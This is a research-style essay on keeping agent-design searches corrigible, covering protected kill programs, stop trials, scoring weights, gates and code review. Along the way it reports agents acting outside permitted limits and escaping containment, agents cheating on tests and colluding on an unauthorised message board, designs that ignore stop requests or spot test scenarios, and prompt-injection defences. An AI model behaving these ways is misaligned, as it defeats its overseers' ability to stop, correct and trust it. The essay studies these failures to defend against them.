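The strongest reason to judge the whole system is that the user has to stop all of it. Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility also covers the subsystems an agent creates, so a well-behaved model can't make up for a background process that nobody can stop.

How often a model obeys stop requests also depends partly on its harness. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that most of the seven models they tested complied less often when the harness gave them no way to verify who had sent the request. On tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, for example, Claude Fable 5's non-compliance rate was 0% with verification and 23% without it. Calling the model corrigible or incorrigible based on either figure alone would be misleading.

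Calling every failed stop incorrigible would make the term too broad. A frozen word processor also fails to respond to the close button. Soares and colleagues observe that it is easy to make simple agents shut down when a button is pressed, and that the problem of corrigibility begins when an agent can consider disabling the button or manipulating the people who might press it. If an agent keeps running because its code discards a cancel signal, and a developer can find and fix the bug in a minute, calling the agent incorrigible suggests a conflict with the developer that doesn't exist.

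If a repair to an agent's stop button lasts, the system had an ordinary software fault, even though it temporarily failed the condition on shutdown. If later rounds of the search keep removing the repair because it lowers the score, the agent and the search together are resisting correction, whatever the model would do if asked. The developers can still change the score or end the search, so they haven't lost control of the larger system. There is no published case of a search repeatedly removing a working stop button.

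Persistence is not itself a fault. A user who leaves an agent to fix a build overnight wants it to try again after the first failure, but also expects it to stop if they press Esc in the morning. Thorstad illustrates how these two wishes are compatible with the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting. The dog prefers to eat it if nobody objects, but prefers to obey when told to drop it. A harness can work the same way if it retries after errors but always stops when the user cancels.

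When a safeguard uses up steps that the agent needs to finish a task, the developer has to decide how many solved tasks to give up to keep the user in control. Soares and colleagues left open how much time and effort an agent should devote to preserving its ability to shut down.

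## How a search can be made to preserve stopping

Some safeguards reduce the number of tasks solved, but developers can protect the code that ends a run by keeping it where the search can't edit it, which has almost no downside.

### Limits outside the editable code

Suppose a small program outside the harness starts each run, enforces the time limit, receives the user's stop request and ends every process the run has started. The search may rewrite the harness, but neither the proposer nor the agent can write to this outer program. The second step of the argument, from persistence to looser limits, then fails because the search can no longer change the file that sets the overall limit. The outer program can also kill a process whose retry wrapper swallows cancellations.

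Zhang and colleagues suggested something similar for the Darwin Gödel Machine. They considered whether to build written safety principles into a self-modifying system from the start, but noted that the system might not keep them through many rounds of editing. One option they thought worth exploring was an "unmodifiable part" able to evaluate and halt the rest. Agents in their system already can't modify the process that selects them, but Zhang and colleagues list allowing this as future work, so the protection may be temporary.

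The program that halts an agent is better kept separate from the evaluator. The halting program is short and rarely needs to change, so developers can lock it. The evaluator has to judge behaviour that changes as the agent improves, so it would become outdated if it were locked.

A limit is better protected by a file permission that prevents edits than by an instruction not to make them, but existing searches that make some files read-only still rely on instructions for others. An outer kill is also crude, because a user who presses Esc usually wants to keep the conversation and redirect the agent. That requires a cancel handler that works with the harness. One solution is to request a clean cancellation first and kill the processes if they are still running five seconds later, so that a faulty handler could delay the stop by at most five seconds. But the kill won't reach a job that the agent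 has started on another machine unless the outer program also controls access to that machine.

OpenAI's developer documentation describes a monitor on the model provider's side that reviews the agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation. What it covers depends on which interface the harness uses to call the model and how the harness preserves the conversation between calls. A search that rewrites those calls, perhaps to save tokens, could therefore change what the monitor can stop without editing anything that looks like a safety feature.

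### Testing the outer stop

An incident at OpenAI shows why developers shouldn't assume that an outer stop works. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run acted outside its permitted limits. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert came about 12 minutes later and that a staff member acknowledged it within another three minutes. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the automatic shutdown failed. Neither account mentions the agent interfering with the shutdown, so the incident is evidence of unreliable stopping machinery, not of a model resisting.

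OpenAI had already been working on faster shutdowns. In an August 2026 technical report on an earlier incident, OpenAI said that staff who received a serious alert should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. It was also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responded. The automatic shutdown would not have helped on 20 September, because somebody did respond. A safer rule would keep the countdown running after someone acknowledged the alert and end the run unless a person explicitly allowed it to continue.

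Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that, after the September incident, OpenAI paused training until it had validated a fix for the gap in its network controls and made further attempts to break the system. Testing the stop itself can be simpler. Developers can start a harmless run, trigger the shutdown by the route a real alert would use, and check from outside that every process has ended. They should repeat the test on the design that wins a search, because a stop that worked on the seed may not end the winning design's background jobs.

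### Giving points for stopping

A protected kill mechanism doesn't make an agent respond well to a typed request such as "leave the database alone". To select for that, a search needs trials in which the right response is to stop. Designs that keep going lose points in these trials, which breaks the third link, from persistence to ignored interruptions.

If a design solves a share $s$ of ordinary tasks and obeys a share $o$ of stops, and stop trials carry a weight $w$, its score is

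$$J = (1-w)s + wo$$

Suppose design A solves 77% of tasks and obeys 40% of stops, while design B solves 74% of tasks and obeys all stops. B scores 3 points lower on tasks and 60 points higher on stops, so it has the higher combined score when $0.60w > 0.03(1-w)$, where $w$ is the weight on stops. This holds when $w$ is above about 4.8%. The table adds a design C, which solves 80% of tasks and obeys 85% of stops.

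| Design | Tasks solved | Stops obeyed | Score at $w$ = 5% | Score at $w$ = 20% | Score at $w$ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77% | 40% | 75.2 | 69.6 | 62.2 |
| B | 74% | 100% | 75.3 | 79.2 | 84.4 |
| C | 80% | 85% | 80.3 | 81.0 | 82.0 |

At a weight of 5%, B's lead over A is far too small for an ordinary benchmark to detect. At 20%, B clearly beats A, but C beats both even though it ignores about one stop in seven. B overtakes C only when the weight exceeds about 29%. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which describes a search for harnesses that are both functional and secure, makes the same objection to weighted sums, that they let a search give up security whenever functionality is easier to gain.

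Developers might instead run one search for success and another for obedience, then merge the results. *Harmony Harness* tried this with functionality and security. The merged harness met both requirements on 53.3% of tasks, compared with 56.7% for a harness evolved for functionality alone. The difference is small, but merging clearly didn't combine the benefits of the two searches.

Stop trials should cover situations where stopping is likely to fail, such as during a retry delay, with a background job running, or just after the harness has summarised a long conversation. The evaluator should check the processes and files directly instead of relying on the agent's report. The trials should also include cases where the agent should continue, such as when a document contains the word "stop", because otherwise a design that halts at any mention of stopping would get full marks.

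### A gate and its error rate

A pass-or-fail gate avoids having to choose a weight. The search rejects any candidate that ignores even one stop, then ranks the rest by tasks solved. But a faulty design can pass by luck. If it ignores each stop independently with probability $\varepsilon$, it passes $n$ trials with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

| Stops ignored | Passes 20 trials | Passes 60 trials | Passes 300 trials |
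|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 36% | 5% | Almost never |
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 55% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 94% | 74% |

Sixty trials would catch a single design that ignores one stop in 20 about 95% of the time, but a search gives many designs a chance to pass. If 60 candidates all had this fault, there would be a 94% chance that at least one passed a 60-trial test. The winner therefore needs a second test with new trials, which a design with this fault would again pass only about 5% of the time. The additional trials can need fairly little computation, because the evaluator can end each one soon after the stop.

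Repeating a trial is useful because agents behave inconsistently. *DarwinX* (2026) notes that runs of the same agent on the same tasks diverge even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's output. But sixty repetitions of one situation are weak evidence of how an agent will behave in any other situation.

A gate that allows no failures might reject every candidate, including the seed. Developers could instead require every candidate to do no worse than the original seed. If they compared each candidate only with its parent, a loss of one percentage point per round could go unnoticed and add up to 20 points after 20 rounds.

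The gate can also apply only to the choice of which design to release. *MOAE* (2026), a method that improves an agent for one query at a time, separates the search for candidates from the choice of which one to deploy. A design search could do the same, keeping a design that fails the gate as a source of ideas without releasing it. Designs derived from it would still need testing, because they may inherit the fault.

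### Designs that recognise the test

A search can overfit to stop trials just as it can to tasks. If every trial uses the same message, a proposer may write code that looks for that message. The interceptor that ended all 120 runs looked for one known notice and would have missed a user who typed "that's enough for now". A model may also notice that a scenario looks artificial and stop only because it suspects a test.

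Developers can reduce this problem by varying the wording, timing and channel of each stop, and by keeping some kinds of trial out of the records that the proposer reads. Trials based on real failures should also help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, in internal use, did unwanted things that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI built new evaluations from those incidents and found that better performance on them also led to safer behaviour in use, though it gives no figures for the improvement. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, a weakness that stop trials lasting only a few steps would miss.

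### A search that includes safety in its score

No published search appears to score agents on whether they stop when told to, but some score other kinds of safety. AgentBreeder, for example, searched over agent designs and selected for both capability and safety. According to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), it converged better than a search with a single objective.

*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed example. Its search edits a safety prompt and a collection of short written procedures called skills, but not the tools. In each round, the proposer changes one component, and the search runs the old and new harnesses on the same tasks. It accepts the change only if the average reward rises by a set margin and a separate check finds no loss of safety, ordinary performance or quality of execution.

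The reward depends on the task. On ordinary tasks it measures completion, $U$, and on harmful requests it measures safety, $S$. The remaining tasks contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads. For these, the reward is

$$R = \lambda_U U + \lambda_S S + \lambda_{US}US$$

The three $\lambda$ values are fixed weights. The last term adds to the score only when the agent both completes the user's task and resists the attack. An equivalent term for stopping could add to the score only when an agent makes progress before an interruption and then obeys it.

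SafeEvolve also trains the model to use the new harness. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, with the evolved skills alone and with the full method. AgentDojo tests resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests responses to harmful requests.

| Measure | Original | Evolved skills only | Skills and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | 59.8% | 65.0% | 61.9% |
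| AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | 60.0% | 60.7% | 56.8% |
| AgentDojo: successful attacks | 2.4% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| AgentHarm: harm score (lower is better) | 56.5 | 16.8 | 12.3 |
| AgentHarm: score on harmless tasks | 83.1 | 77.5 | 71.3 |

The middle column is the most relevant to design search because only the harness changed. The harm score fell by 40 points while performance on AgentDojo improved slightly. This is good evidence that a search can improve a safety property when the search's score includes that property.

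Mao and colleagues' full method lowered this model's score on AgentHarm's harmless tasks by nearly 12 points, although they say the method strengthens safety without sacrificing capability. Their second model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, gained about 20 points on the same measure, so the loss isn't inevitable. They also found a small increase in runs that were safe but incomplete.

SafeEvolve included no stop trials, and its gains in resisting prompt injection may not carry over to stopping. One of its skills instructs the agent to treat outside material as evidence and not as authority. This is a sound defence against attackers, but it could also make agents less likely to obey a genuine halt notice in a tool's output. Developers would therefore need to send stop instructions through a channel the agent has reason to trust.

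Adding safety to the score may not be enough if the search also trains the model. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that one small Qwen model's safety score fell from 99% to 70% when it trained itself without a safety term. A reward for safe answers only partly prevented the decline. A penalty for changing the internal features that drive refusals kept the safety score above 95% with the same gain in capability. The penalty is similar to a protected limit, but it protects part of the model instead of part of the harness.

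### Credit for giving up

Stop trials leave the original reward for persistence in place. A benchmark can weaken the link between its success score and persistence by including unsolvable tasks and rewarding an honest report of failure. Comparing each design with its seed at the same budget would show how much of a gain comes from additional attempts, but it wouldn't reward stopping.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built 1,036 tasks meant to be unsolvable from four existing benchmarks. They ran three strong models on the original tasks and removed the tools that every successful run had used. People checked a sample of 283 tasks and agreed that over 94% of them had become impossible. Agents had to judge before starting whether each task was feasible, and the right answer was to stop.

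GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved the most ordinary tasks, 59.6% against 51.1% for GPT-5.5, but wrongly continued on 54.6% of the impossible ones. A score based only on ordinary tasks would rank DeepSeek-V4-Pro first, while GPT-5.5 would move ahead if impossible tasks made up more than about 21% of the score. The agent's structure also mattered, since splitting the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average rate of wrongly continuing from 54.6% to 17.5%. A design search could find such a change if its score rewarded agents for stopping on impossible tasks.

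These agents made their decision before doing any work, but an ordinary agent often learns that a task is hopeless only by failing. Credit for honestly reporting failure doesn't necessarily make an agent give up sooner. Suppose a fifth of tasks are impossible, and the agent solves each of the others with probability 0.3 per attempt. The benchmark gives one point for a solution and one for reporting failure on an impossible task. With a perfect checker, the agent should still use every attempt, because reporting failure after the last one earns the same point.

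The result changes if the checker accepts a fifth of wrong answers, because every attempt at an impossible task could then turn an honest report into a false success. If $q$ is the probability that the task is impossible, another attempt is worthwhile when

$$0.3(1-q) > 0.2q$$

The left side is the chance of solving the task, and the right side is the chance of losing the credit for an honest report. The inequality holds until $q$ reaches 0.6. Because $q$ rises from 0.2 to just under 0.6 after five rejected attempts and to 0.68 after six, the agent should give up after the sixth. Where the checker is reliable, the benchmark can shorten runs only if it also penalizes each attempt.

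Developers can't label a task impossible just because every agent has failed it. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 tasks that no agent had solved. Of these, 78 had a working reference solution and no visible fault in the set-up, while the rest needed repair, exclusion or more evidence. Rewarding agents for giving up on all 125 would have taught them to abandon many tasks that can be solved.

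Leaving impossible tasks unlabelled is also dangerous. OpenAI's models rarely gave up in the evaluation behind its August report, and no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents discussed tasks on an unauthorised message board, and 93% of those tasks were among the 198. Redwood Research's independent investigation of the incident also found that the agents looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by accident.

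*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives agents coding tasks they can pass only by cheating, and reports that stronger models generally cheat more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used similar tasks in which an agent could report the faulty test instead of cheating. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was left out. A search that can edit the prompt and rewards only passing tests might well add such a sentence. But the model matters too, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

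Even a design that gives up honestly could still swallow a cancellation, so credit for giving up can't replace stop trials.

### Reading the code changes

Human reviewers can catch changes that weaken the safeguards in the second or third link before anyone uses the design. Zhang and colleagues kept a traceable record of every modification, which makes such review practical, but they warn that repeated self-modification could produce code too complex for people to understand. A search like SafeEvolve, which changes one component at a time and can undo each change, is easier to review than one that rewrites the whole harness.

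| Change | What a reader can check | What needs a test run |
|---|---|---|
| A retry wrapper | Whether it passes on a cancellation | Whether every surrounding loop also stops |
| A higher step limit | The old and new numbers | How much longer runs become |
| Background jobs | Whether the harness tracks each process | Whether a stop ends them all |
| A prompt that discourages giving up | The wording | Whether the model still obeys the user |
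| A new way to summarise conversations | What the summary is supposed to keep | Whether it keeps the user's restrictions |

Changes to prompts are the hardest to judge by reading. In tests after the July incident, OpenAI replaced a lightweight research set-up with its production harness and system prompt, which reduced the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task by a factor of more than 100. A search that shortened such a prompt to save tokens could remove the sentences responsible for that reduction, and the edit might look harmless.

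A new model may change how an agent responds to restrictions even when the harness stays the same. OpenAI reports that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, while its long-running model often kept trying. Developers therefore need to repeat the stop trials whenever they put a new model into an old harness.

Rejecting a bad change may not remove its influence either. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Nearly all the cheats in the shared record were labelled as rejected, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one there. Those agents were solving tasks rather than designing harnesses, but many proposers also read an archive of earlier attempts. If that archive contains a design that gained points by ignoring stops, a later proposer may copy the idea even though a reviewer rejected it.
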